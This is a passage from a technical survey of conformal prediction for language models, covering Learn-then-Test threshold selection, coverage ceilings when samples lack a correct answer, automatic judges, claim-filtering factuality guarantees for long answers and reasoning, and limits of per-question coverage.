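Split conformal prediction takes a single threshold from a sorted list of scores, but this method has three thresholds that interact. A developer who tried thousands of combinations on the calibration questions and kept the best might pick one that was merely lucky. Quach and colleagues guard against this with Learn-then-Test, a 2021 framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors that turns the choice into a series of statistical tests.

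The error rate of a combination is the share of all questions for which its set contains no acceptable answer. For each combination, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that this rate is above the permitted rate $\alpha$. One builds sets for $n$ calibration questions and counts the failures. The p-value is the probability of so few failures if the error rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p = \mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{Binom}(n, \alpha) \le \text{number of failures}\bigr)$$

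A combination passes if its p-value is at most $\delta$, for example 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a combination can fail on at most 4 of 100 calibration questions and still pass, or on about 84 of 1,000. The allowed failure rate approaches 10% as the number of calibration questions grows.

Testing many combinations at the 5% level would let some bad ones through by chance. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues first use a separate part of the calibration data to rank the promising combinations from most to least likely to pass. They then test the combinations in that order on the remaining data and stop at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad combination only if it approves the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The developer can then freely pick the approved combination that best balances small sets and few unnecessary samples.

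### What the guarantee covers

For the chosen thresholds, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{the set contains some } y \text{ with } A(y) = 1 \mid \text{calibration data}\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha\Bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold whose answer sets contain an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new questions. This is stronger than split conformal prediction, which guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets.

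A set that meets the guarantee can contain one acceptable answer and seven bad ones, without indicating which is which. Coverage is still marginal, so it may be lower for some kinds of question. The calibration prompts and the new prompts must be independent draws from the same source, which rules out conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones. Quach and colleagues have a second procedure that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct, but it applies to parts of an answer, not to the set as a whole.

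They tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Model | When an answer is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with GPT-2 small | An automatic labeller assigns the same labels for 14 conditions as it does for a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA questions | LLaMA-13B | It matches a listed answer exactly, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

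Over 100 random splits, the average error rate never exceeded the target on any task. On TriviaQA, averaged over all the error rates tested, the sets from Max and Sum were less than half the size of those from a baseline that counts samples and keeps them all. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were competitive in size, but Max drew far fewer samples than the baseline after the first acceptable one.

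Discarding near-duplicates explains much of the reduction in set size. When Quach and colleagues added this step to the counting baseline, its sets became about as small as those of the other methods, though it still drew more samples than necessary. Calibration can also turn a filter off, as it did with the minimum quality filter in one run on news summaries, where the program discarded summaries only for being too similar to earlier ones.

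### When no sample is correct

Every answer in the set has to come from the samples. If none of the 20 permitted samples is acceptable for 12% of questions, the set fails on those questions whatever the thresholds are, and coverage cannot exceed 88%. A developer who wants 90% coverage and has 1,000 calibration questions, 120 of them without an acceptable sample, could proceed in three ways:

- **Learn-then-Test** approves no combination, because even the most generous one fails on 120 questions and the limit is about 84. The developer gets no thresholds, which is at least a clear warning.
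- **Split conformal prediction** can give the 120 questions an infinite score. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, and only 880 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite too. The set then includes every sample and covers 88%.
- **Dropping the 120 questions** makes 90% coverage possible on the rest. Over all questions, coverage is then only guaranteed to be 0.9 × 0.88, or about 79%.

Dropping questions is common. Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, remove every question for which no sampled answer matches the correct one before they split their data into calibration and test sets. Their test therefore excludes the questions on which the method must fail. Users of the system can't remove these questions, because identifying them requires knowing the correct answer.

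Drawing more samples increases the highest possible coverage, but only for questions the model sometimes gets right. Suppose a model never gives the right answer to 10% of questions and gives it 30% of the time for each of the others. The highest possible coverage is then 75% with 5 samples, 87% with 10 and 89.9% with 20, and it can't exceed 90% with any number of samples.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, the review of more than 106 studies, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo describe two other ways to handle missing answers. TRON limits each source of error separately. If the samples lack a correct answer for at most 5% of questions, and filtering loses it in at most 5% of the remaining cases, the total error is at most $0.05 + 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.05$, or 9.75%. TRON uses calibration data to find how many samples it needs to meet the first limit, but no number is enough to meet a 5% limit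 if the model cannot answer 12% of the questions. COPU adds the true answer to the candidates if the model did not produce it. This gives every calibration question a score, but COPU cannot add the true answer for a new question, because that answer is unknown.

### Estimating the ceiling in advance

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest achievable error rate before they choose a threshold. Let $l_i$ be 1 if none of the samples for calibration question $i$ is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Their minimum risk level is

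$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i$$

With 120 failures among 1,000 questions, this minimum is 0.1199, so a 10% target cannot be met. For a feasible target, they score each sample and lower the cutoff until the number of calibration failures plus one, divided by $n + 1$, is at most $\alpha$. This is the rule of conformal risk control, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Because the rule adds one to the failure count, the lowest target it can meet is 121/1,001, or 0.1209, slightly above the stated minimum.

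A small calibration set can also make an impossible target look feasible. If the true ceiling is 88%, a set of 100 questions has nine or fewer failures about 23% of the time, and the rule would then accept a target of 90%. With 1,000 questions, this happens about 2% of the time. Learn-then-Test limits the probability of this mistake to at most $\delta$, and with 100 questions it would make the mistake less than 1% of the time.

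Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of 4,000 questions, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage was close to the target or higher above the minimum risk level, but usually missed the target below it. Additional samples lowered the minimum by less and less. The samples contained a correct answer for more questions than the model's most likely answer got right, so a set can include some correct answers that a single reply would miss.

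The ceiling can be very low. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) defines "matchability" as the share of questions whose reference answer appears among the samples. The model rewrites each question in five ways and gives ten answers to each version. The method groups the 50 answers by meaning and adds groups to the set, largest first, until their combined share of the answers passes a calibrated threshold. It raises the threshold for questions on which the answers disagree.

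The table shows the coverage Azizi measured with a 90% target and, in brackets, the average number of distinct answers per set. AmbigQA and AmbigInst contain ambiguous questions, and the other four datasets contain factual ones.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 93.5% (1.00) | 85.9% (2.32) | 93.5% (1.96) |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% (1.82) | 81.1% (2.27) | 67.8% (1.74) |
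| OpenNQ | 70.0% (1.20) | 73.3% (1.61) | 55.6% (1.51) |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% (1.30) | 73.3% (3.90) | 63.3% (2.17) |
| PopQA | 53.3% (1.74) | 48.7% (3.57) | 37.3% (1.94) |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% (1.77) | 34.0% (2.31) | 20.7% (1.66) |

In 16 of the 18 cases, coverage exactly equaled matchability, so no other threshold could have raised it. Only two of the 18 cases reached 90% coverage. The individual figures are rough because the test sets had only 60 to 150 questions, but the shortfalls are far too large to be due to chance.

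These sets are also small, which makes the low coverage easy to overlook. With Gemma on SimpleQA, sets contained fewer than two answers on average, and 79% of them did not include the right one. The model kept giving the same few wrong answers, so the sets stayed small even when the threshold was high enough to admit almost any answer. A small set is therefore evidence that the model is consistent, but it is weak evidence of correctness unless matchability is high.

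Azizi tries to find the questions for which a guarantee is realistic. A simple classifier predicts from the question alone whether the samples will contain the right answer, and the threshold is calibrated only on the questions it selects. If $\rho$ is the share of selected questions that have no matching sample after all, then

$$1 - \alpha - \rho \;\le\; \text{coverage on selected questions} \;\le\; 1 - \rho$$

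The upper limit holds because no set can cover an unmatched question. The lower limit holds because, by the usual ranking argument, the reference answer's score is within the threshold at least $1 - \alpha$ of the time, and in the worst case the questions where this happens include all the unmatched ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, coverage is between 70% and 80%.

In the 78 of 120 evaluations where the classifier was usable, coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions, compared with 65% on all questions. Coverage on the selected questions was still 16 points below the target because the classifier often selected questions the model couldn't answer. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, as matchability rose only from 61.1% with Qwen3-8B to 66.0% with Qwen3-32B.

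### Token probabilities or agreement among samples

The quality score in conformal language modelling comes from token probabilities, which users of many closed models cannot see. They can instead measure how well an answer agrees with the model's other samples. Conformal methods use scores only to rank answers, so rough measurements can be enough. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence could take 9,604 samples, but 10 or 20 often show which answers the model gives most frequently.

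LofreeCP, one of the methods that Ashby and colleagues review, starts with the share of samples that give a particular answer. Many answers tie on this measure, since 20 samples allow only 20 different shares. It therefore adds two terms, which makes the nonconformity score

$$s = -\text{frequency} + \lambda_1 \times \text{entropy of the samples} - \lambda_2 \times \text{similarity to the most frequent answer}$$

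A higher score means a less trustworthy answer. ConU, another method in the review, first groups the samples by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as evidence for each other.

*TECP*, short for token-entropy conformal prediction, scores each answer without comparing it with the others. At every position it computes the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, and it adds these up over the answer's $L$ tokens:

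$$U(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Xu and Lu call this score logit-free, but it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. It also tends to favour short answers, because each additional token can only increase the sum.

They compared the score with ConU on TriviaQA and CoQA, using six open models and ten samples per question. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the sets contained almost nine of the ten samples, and at 90% they contained about one. A score unrelated to correctness would give the same sizes, because a threshold that admits 90% of the correct samples would admit 90% of all samples. A good score could also produce these sizes if nearly all the samples were correct. The sizes are therefore no evidence that token entropy helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

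A more basic problem is that the calibration step pools the scores of all correct samples, so a question with ten correct samples counts ten times as much as a question with one. Suppose half the questions are easy, with ten correct low-entropy samples each, and the other half are hard, with one correct high-entropy sample each. Easy questions then supply 10 of every 11 scores. The threshold that admits 90% of the scores excludes every correct answer to a hard question, so coverage is about 50%. ConU avoids this by using one score per question, taken from the correct sample closest to the reference answer.

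In a broader comparison, Ashby and colleagues used published results for 30 conformal methods and found that methods without logits did better on both set size and coverage. They had expected the opposite. The biggest difference was that methods without logits fell short of the target coverage by much less on average. They give two explanations: token probabilities are often miscalibrated, and agreement among samples may be a more direct sign of a correct meaning. The latest version of their review is marked as submitted to *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*.

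Both could explain the smaller sets. Neither explains the difference in coverage well, because the conformal guarantee holds for any score, however badly calibrated. Li and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of their score, which changed the size of the sets but hardly changed coverage. If one group of methods falls short of its target coverage more often, the more likely causes are small test sets, differences between calibration and test data, or the treatment of questions without a correct sample. LofreeCP and ConU both assume that the samples contain a correct answer, so some of their results may come from easier questions.

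About 60% of the pooled tasks also had a fixed list of options, so the comparison is only partly about free text. Results for single datasets are mixed. On TriviaQA with a 90% target, COPU, which uses token probabilities, produced the smallest sets, and ConU produced the second smallest. A fair test would apply both kinds of score to the same samples from the same models and keep every question. It would also need more closed models, which made up only 19% of those in the literature. None of the 224 different models was from Anthropic.

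### Who decides what is correct

The guarantee covers only whether the set contains an answer that the admission function accepts. That answer may still be wrong if the function is inaccurate, and in nearly all of these experiments the function was an automatic judge.

An overly strict judge does not invalidate the guarantee. If it never accepts a bad answer, every set that passes contains a truly acceptable answer, so true coverage is at least as high as measured coverage. Quach and colleagues prove this for their method. However, the sets become larger than necessary, or the target appears unattainable. On TriviaQA, exact matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

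A judge that is too lenient does break the guarantee. True coverage can only be guaranteed to reach

$$1 - \alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{the judge accepts an answer in the set, but none is acceptable})$$

This last probability can be large even if the judge rarely makes a mistake, since a set needs only one accepted answer to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers and its mistakes are independent, it would accept at least one of 20 bad answers 33% of the time. In the earlier example, where 12% of questions had no correct sample, a third of those questions would seem to have one. The ceiling would appear to be 92% instead of 88%, so a target of 90% would look feasible. Real samples often repeat the same wrong answer, so the judge's mistakes would be less independent and the effect probably smaller.

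The automatic labeller that judges reports in the X-ray task can be too lenient. It accepted a generated report that placed scarring in the right lung, although the radiologist had found it in the left, because its 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. A guarantee calibrated with this labeller therefore allows errors about which lung is affected, which could matter a great deal to a patient.

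ROUGE-L can err in either direction because it compares wording rather than meaning. For a news story about debris from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the 16th and 19th sampled summaries both link a piece of a boat found off Oregon to the tsunami and describe the environmental threat as small. Their wording differs in little more than "may be" and "suspected to be". The ROUGE-L check rejected the 16th and accepted the 19th, so the set seemed to need three more samples to include an acceptable summary.

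With a similarity score, the meaning of 90% coverage also depends on the cutoff. Li and colleagues repeated their tests with cutoffs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and both the coverage and the lowest achievable error rate changed. Azizi combined several tests of word overlap and similarity, then had a language model recheck the answers that those tests had failed to match. Rechecking can correct for tests that are too strict, but it did not cover all the accepted matches, and false matches would make coverage look higher than it is.

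Standard experiments cannot reveal such mistakes, because the same judge assesses both the calibration and the test answers. If it wrongly accepts the same kind of answer in both, measured coverage will still match the target. Quach and colleagues consider judgements by real users, or a majority vote of human annotators, the most reliable option, though collecting them is often expensive. It would be cheaper to have people examine a random sample of the sets that the judge passed, and to subtract the share in which they find no acceptable answer from the reported coverage.

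## Removing uncertain claims from long answers with a conformal guarantee

A set of alternative answers is awkward when the answers are long, since few readers would want to compare eight versions of a biography, each mixing true and false statements. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single shortened answer. They split a model's answer into claims, score each claim and delete those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using held-out examples so that, with a chosen probability, the remaining text contains no false claim, a property they call conformal factuality.

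### Scoring claims and setting the threshold

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie that breaks down into five claims. The table shows which claims remain at each of two thresholds.

| Claim | Score | True? | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| She discovered radium in 1902 | 0.70 | No (1898) | Kept | Deleted |
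| She taught at the Sorbonne | 0.60 | Yes | Kept | Deleted |
| She died in 1936 | 0.30 | No (1934) | Deleted | Deleted |

At 0.50 the text still has the wrong date for radium. At 0.75 both remaining claims are true, but the true claim about the Sorbonne is also gone.

To choose the threshold, one needs a calibration set of answers whose claims someone has already checked. The nonconformity score of each answer is the highest score among its false claims, or zero if it has none, because any threshold above that score removes every error. For the Curie biography it is 0.70. The threshold is then the usual conformal quantile of these scores, which might be 0.75 for a 90% guarantee and 0.50 for a 70% guarantee. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions,

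$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee applies to whole answers. A factuality of 90% means nine in ten shortened answers contain no errors, which is a much stricter standard than nine in ten claims being true.

A shortened text still corresponds to a conformal set, the set of all fuller statements that imply it. "Curie was born in Warsaw" is compatible with any year of birth, so deleting the year enlarges the set. Replacing a claim with a vaguer one would also enlarge it, but Mohri and Hashimoto only delete claims in their experiments.

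GPT-4 splits the answers into claims and later merges the remaining ones into prose. The guarantee holds for the merged text only if merging adds no claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the text so they can check this.

### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (competition problems). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. The table gives approximate results for their best scoring method.

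| Dataset | Answers without errors, before | Answers without errors, after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | One half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | One quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | One tenth |

Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filtered text was usually less detailed but not empty. Average factuality over 1,000 random splits was close to the target, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points between splits. This variation is unsurprising because each split used 25 answers to set the threshold and another 25 to test it.

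The most promising method measured agreement among samples. GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, then judged whether each supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The alternative asked GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim, as a number from 0 to 1. Both gave a reasonable balance between factuality and the amount of text deleted. The comparison does not fully separate the two methods, because five samples produce many tied scores and Mohri and Hashimoto used the stated confidence to break the ties.

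Another way to score a claim is to compare it with a reference text, if one is available. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave language models the relevant source and asked them to rate each claim. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no judgements, and averaging several ratings helped, but larger models were not consistently better raters. On biographies, a small model trained to recognize whether one text supports another did at least as well as the language models. They estimated that it needed about 3% of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of the models in the comparison.

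Even with a good score, filtering removes some true claims. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies claim filtering to image descriptions, the filter removed the true claim "There is a wine glass on the table" because its score of 0.927 was below the threshold of 0.940.

### Guarantees for groups of questions

A single threshold can give 90% factuality on average while doing much worse on some subjects. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied one threshold to GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people on Wikipedia and found that the error rate depended on how many views a person's page had.

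They let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic or the popularity of the page. For this they use the pinball loss. If $s$ is an answer's nonconformity score and $g$ the proposed threshold, the loss is

$$\ell_\alpha(s - g) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(s-g) & \text{if } s \ge g \\ \alpha\,(g-s) & \text{if } s < g \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a threshold that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The constant $g$ with the lowest average loss is the 90% quantile, which is close to the ordinary conformal threshold. Cherian and colleagues replace the constant with a weighted sum of the features and fit the weights. The fit has to include the new question, whose score is unknown, so they try possible values for that score and take the highest one that does not exceed its own fitted threshold. With one feature per group,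 and a small random adjustment to make the rate exact, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the text is acceptable} \mid \text{question in group } G) = 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every group } G$$

For groups that don't overlap, this is much like calibrating on each one separately, but the regression also handles overlapping groups. On the biographies, the error rate stayed near its target whether a page was popular or obscure. The filter kept more claims about well-known people than about obscure ones, about whom the model makes more mistakes. The test accepted biographies with up to three false claims, because the available scores were too weak to guarantee zero errors without deleting most of the text.

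### Letting the guaranteed level vary

Cherian and colleagues also tried to keep more of the text, partly by improving the scores. They combined four scores: agreement among samples, stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the token probability the model gives to its own judgement that the claim is true. They chose the weights that kept the most claims on separate data. On medical questions with a 90% target, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement alone.

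That still removes most of the answer, so their second method fixes the amount of text to keep and lets the guaranteed level vary. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but lowering the guarantee to 63% kept almost all of it.

The method first estimates, from separate data, the highest level at which an answer like this one would keep at least 70% of its claims. It then calibrates the threshold for that level. The levels themselves must be accurate, and the guarantee for any group $G$ and range of levels $I$ is

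$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no false claims} \mid \text{level} \in I,\, G) = \mathbb{E}[\text{level} \mid \text{level} \in I,\, G]$$

For example, among medical answers with a level between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% contain no false claims. In tests, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates of answers without false claims well. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

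At a level of 63%, more than a third of the filtered answers contain at least one false claim, and the reader has to decide whether that is good enough. A claim counts as false here if GPT-3.5 Turbo found no support for it in a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the reference answers.

### Why reasoning needs a different filter

Deleting claims one at a time suits biographies because a person's stated birthplace can be correct even if their stated profession is wrong. But the steps of a proof depend on each other. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the usual proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, where "$p^2$ is even" is justified only if the text still contains "$p^2 = 2q^2$".

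Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from MATH. Four points lie on a line, their coordinates involve two unknown numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the task is to find $p + q$. GPT-4's solution begins as follows:

1. The slope is $-3/2$.
2. The slope is also $-9/(p-2)$.
3. Setting these equal gives $-3/2 = -9/(p-2)$.
4. Therefore $p = 8$.

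All four steps are correct, but the solution later gives $q = -16.5$ instead of $-21.5$ for $-3/2 = (q+5)/11$. Claim-by-claim filtering removed this error, but it also removed step 2, which left only one of the two expressions before the phrase "setting these equal". The remaining statements were all true, but the argument was incomplete.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, meaning that each remaining claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. They ask GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. For any threshold, the filter first removes the claims whose risk exceeds it, then every claim that depends directly or indirectly on a removed claim.

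Calibration uses the text that remains after both stages. For each calibration answer, one raises the permitted risk and records the level at which the remaining text is no longer both coherent and correct. The usual conformal quantile of these levels then sets the limit for new answers. One could instead calibrate the ordinary filter and remove unsupported claims afterwards, but the calibration would not account for the errors removed in the second step, so factuality would exceed the target and the text would be shorter than necessary.

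On MATH, the graph-based filter reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues improved the risk scores by averaging each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims derived from it. A claim probably deserves less trust if everything derived from it looks doubtful.

GPT had a lower error rate when it was asked to complete the coherent filtered solutions than when it was asked to complete the others.

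| Permitted error rate of the filter | No filtered text | After claim-by-claim filtering | After graph-based filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

The graphs are the method's weak point. If people judge the filtered texts directly, the lower bound on factuality holds even when the graphs are wrong. If the labels assume that the graphs are right, which takes less work, the bound depends on that assumption. GPT-4o struggled to produce graphs for long solutions. For biographies, it produced meaningless graphs, some with circular dependencies, because a list of facts about a person has no order of deduction.

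### Correcting errors during generation

Filtering can delete a wrong step but can't replace it with a correct one. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) combined a dependency graph with checks during generation. Their system checks that each new step obeys physical laws, is logically consistent with earlier steps and matches any accompanying formulas or images. If a step fails, the system keeps the verified steps and generates a different continuation. At the end, it applies a conformal filter to the graph.

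At a target of 90%, this method kept 80% of the claims, while claim-by-claim filtering kept 65% at comparable factuality. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, 91.7% of its output was scientifically valid, compared with 84.5% for claim-by-claim filtering and 76.8% for unfiltered GPT-4. It took an average of 53 seconds per problem.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the conformal part. On PhyX, a version without the dependency graph had higher accuracy than the full system (53.1% against 50.1%) and slightly higher validity (92.1% against 91.7%). The system used ByteDance's Doubao model, so the comparison with GPT-4 reflects differences between the models as well as the effect of the method. On MATH, the system's accuracy was 49%, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason.

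Mo and colleagues prove the guarantee by treating the graph as a fixed function of the question and the finished answer. This works if the calibration answers come from the same procedure as new answers, with the same retries and settings. If the rule for rejecting a step changes after calibration, the system writes different texts and the old threshold no longer applies.

### Sampling a better answer

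Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave the text of each answer alone and change which answers the system is likely to give. They multiply the scores of an answer's claims, each rated on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct, to get a score $S(y \mid x)$ for the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$. The system then samples from the model's own distribution, restricted to answers that score at least $\tau$:

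$$p^{\tau}(y \mid x) \propto p_\beta(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}\{S(y \mid x) \ge \tau\}$$

This is a Bayesian posterior, with the language model as the prior and a high score as the observation. The prior $p_\beta$ also gives "I don't know" probability $\beta$. That reply always passes the threshold and counts as correct, so the system can return it when no other answer passes.

In practice they draw 20 answers per question and set $\beta = 0.1$. Let $a$ be the share of the 20 that pass the threshold and $w$ the share that pass but contain a false claim. The probability of returning an answer with an error is

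$$H(\tau) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,w}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,a}$$

If four answers pass and one of them has an error, $a$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 0.05. The system says "I don't know" 36% of the time and returns the faulty answer 16% of the time. A slightly higher threshold can make this worse: if it excludes one of the three correct answers, the risk rises to 19%. The usual conformal argument requires the risk never to rise with the threshold, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace $H(\tau)$ with its highest value at $\tau$ or any stricter threshold. They call this $\bar{H}$ and choose the lowest $\tau$ for which

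$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{H}_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee is exact for a system that draws 20 answers and picks among them in this way. It holds for sampling from the full restricted distribution only in the limit of many samples per calibration question.

An experiment compared posterior sampling with claim deletion on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored them and GPT-5.4 labeled the claims. Both methods met their factuality targets. On MATH, deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Posterior sampling lost far fewer, and the share of its returned solutions that were complete rose with the target. This is its main advantage over deletion: if one of 20 attempts is correct from start to finish, it can return that attempt, whereas deletion can only remove claims from the attempt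 it has.

The result for biographies is less clear. Posterior sampling refuses the hard questions and leaves its other answers at full length, while deletion spreads its cuts over all the questions. The answers posterior sampling gave were more complete and more helpful than the filtered ones, but slightly more likely to contain errors. Deletion also had the higher average quality once refusals were counted, because GPT-5.4, which judged the quality, rated a heavily edited biography above "I don't know".

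The experiment omitted a graph-based filter, which would have been the stronger competitor on MATH. It also didn't have people judge the answers, and Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that users might value a refusal differently.

### Meeting the guarantee by saying almost nothing

An empty answer contains no false claims, so all of these guarantees count it as a success. A system could reach any target by leaving enough answers blank. If a fraction $b$ of the original answers are free of errors and the system blanks answers at random, it reaches a factuality of $F$ while keeping a share of the text equal to

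$$\frac{1 - F}{1 - b}$$

Any filter should at least do better than random blanking. At the factuality Mohri and Hashimoto reached, random blanking would keep about 27% of the biographies, 32% of the answers to Natural Questions and 40% of the MATH solutions. Their filter kept about 50%, 75% and 90% of the claims, respectively, so it clearly met this standard.

Results on harder tasks are much worse. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three question datasets, with retrieved documents as evidence. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported by the evidence. The table gives the range after filtering across the six combinations of model and dataset.

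| | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers, counting empty ones | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any content left | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The filter kept 4.4% of the claims in the worst case at the 95% target. Random blanking would have kept at least 6%, even at the highest factuality in the table, so the scores in that case were evidently too poor to be worth using.

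The guarantee can also mean little for the answers a user actually reads. At the 95% target, the combination with the fewest non-empty answers had content left in 9.7% of cases. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. Since these were all non-empty, only 57% to 71% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, although the rate across all answers, including empty ones, was above 95%.

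Chen and colleagues propose separately reporting the share of answers that are not empty, the factuality of those answers, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. In their tests, filters often left little useful text at high factuality targets. When they replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, factuality fell well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set raised factuality again but left many more answers empty.

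Still, an empty answer is sometimes the right one. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote a biography of a Colombian high jumper, including a date of birth and a personal best. The filter deleted every claim, and the final text said that the model was uncertain and suggested using a search engine. A reader can see that this reply contains no information, but may not notice that a fluent biography is full of errors. The objection is strongest when a company advertises 95% factuality without saying how many of its answers are blank.

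## From a conformal guarantee to a stated confidence

Users cannot tell from a conformal system's 90% coverage how far to trust any one answer. Suppose half of all questions are easy and their prediction sets always contain the right answer, while the other half are hard and their sets contain it 80% of the time. Coverage is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, but a stated confidence of 90% would be too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

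### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each question

The obvious remedy is to require 90% coverage for every question separately. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that this leads to useless sets, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a procedure covers the truth with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ for every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then for almost every input $x$ that has zero probability of occurring twice, and for every candidate $y$,

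$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where the probability is over calibration sets. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each wrong answer is also in the set at least 90% of the time, so a question with four options gets at least 3.6 of them on average. Leaving out options at random, without any model, does equally well.

The proof takes a question $x$ and a wrong answer $y$, and compares our world with one that differs only in that $y$ is the right answer to $x$. In that second world, the procedure has to include $y$ at least 90% of the time. If $x$ has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, 1,000 calibration questions contain it with a probability of at most 0.1%. Otherwise the calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the procedure must include $y$ at least 89.9% of the time in ours too. This version of the argument matters for language models because prompts are finite strings,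 so none has a probability of exactly zero, but most are rare enough for the bound to be almost as bad as if they did.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a procedure with this guarantee gives uninformative sets even for well-behaved distributions, because it has to allow for strange ones. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility again from limits on how small a set can be at a single input.

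In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) weakened the requirement to 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because errors then affect at most 1% of people, which is at most a tenth of any such group. For numerical predictions, they prove that no method can produce much shorter intervals than this one. The requirement becomes manageable only for a limited set of groups, such as the topics and popularity levels that Cherian and colleagues used for biographies.

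Calibration is a weaker requirement than coverage on each question, because it only averages over answers given the same stated confidence. In the opening example, a system whose score separated easy questions from hard ones could report 1.0 for the easy ones and 0.8 for the hard ones, but reporting 0.9 for every question would also be calibrated. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri et al., 2025) argues that this average calibration is difficult to use for decisions. It instead requires calibration within groups of questions and answers, and gives methods with guarantees that hold for any data distribution.

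### Venn–Abers prediction

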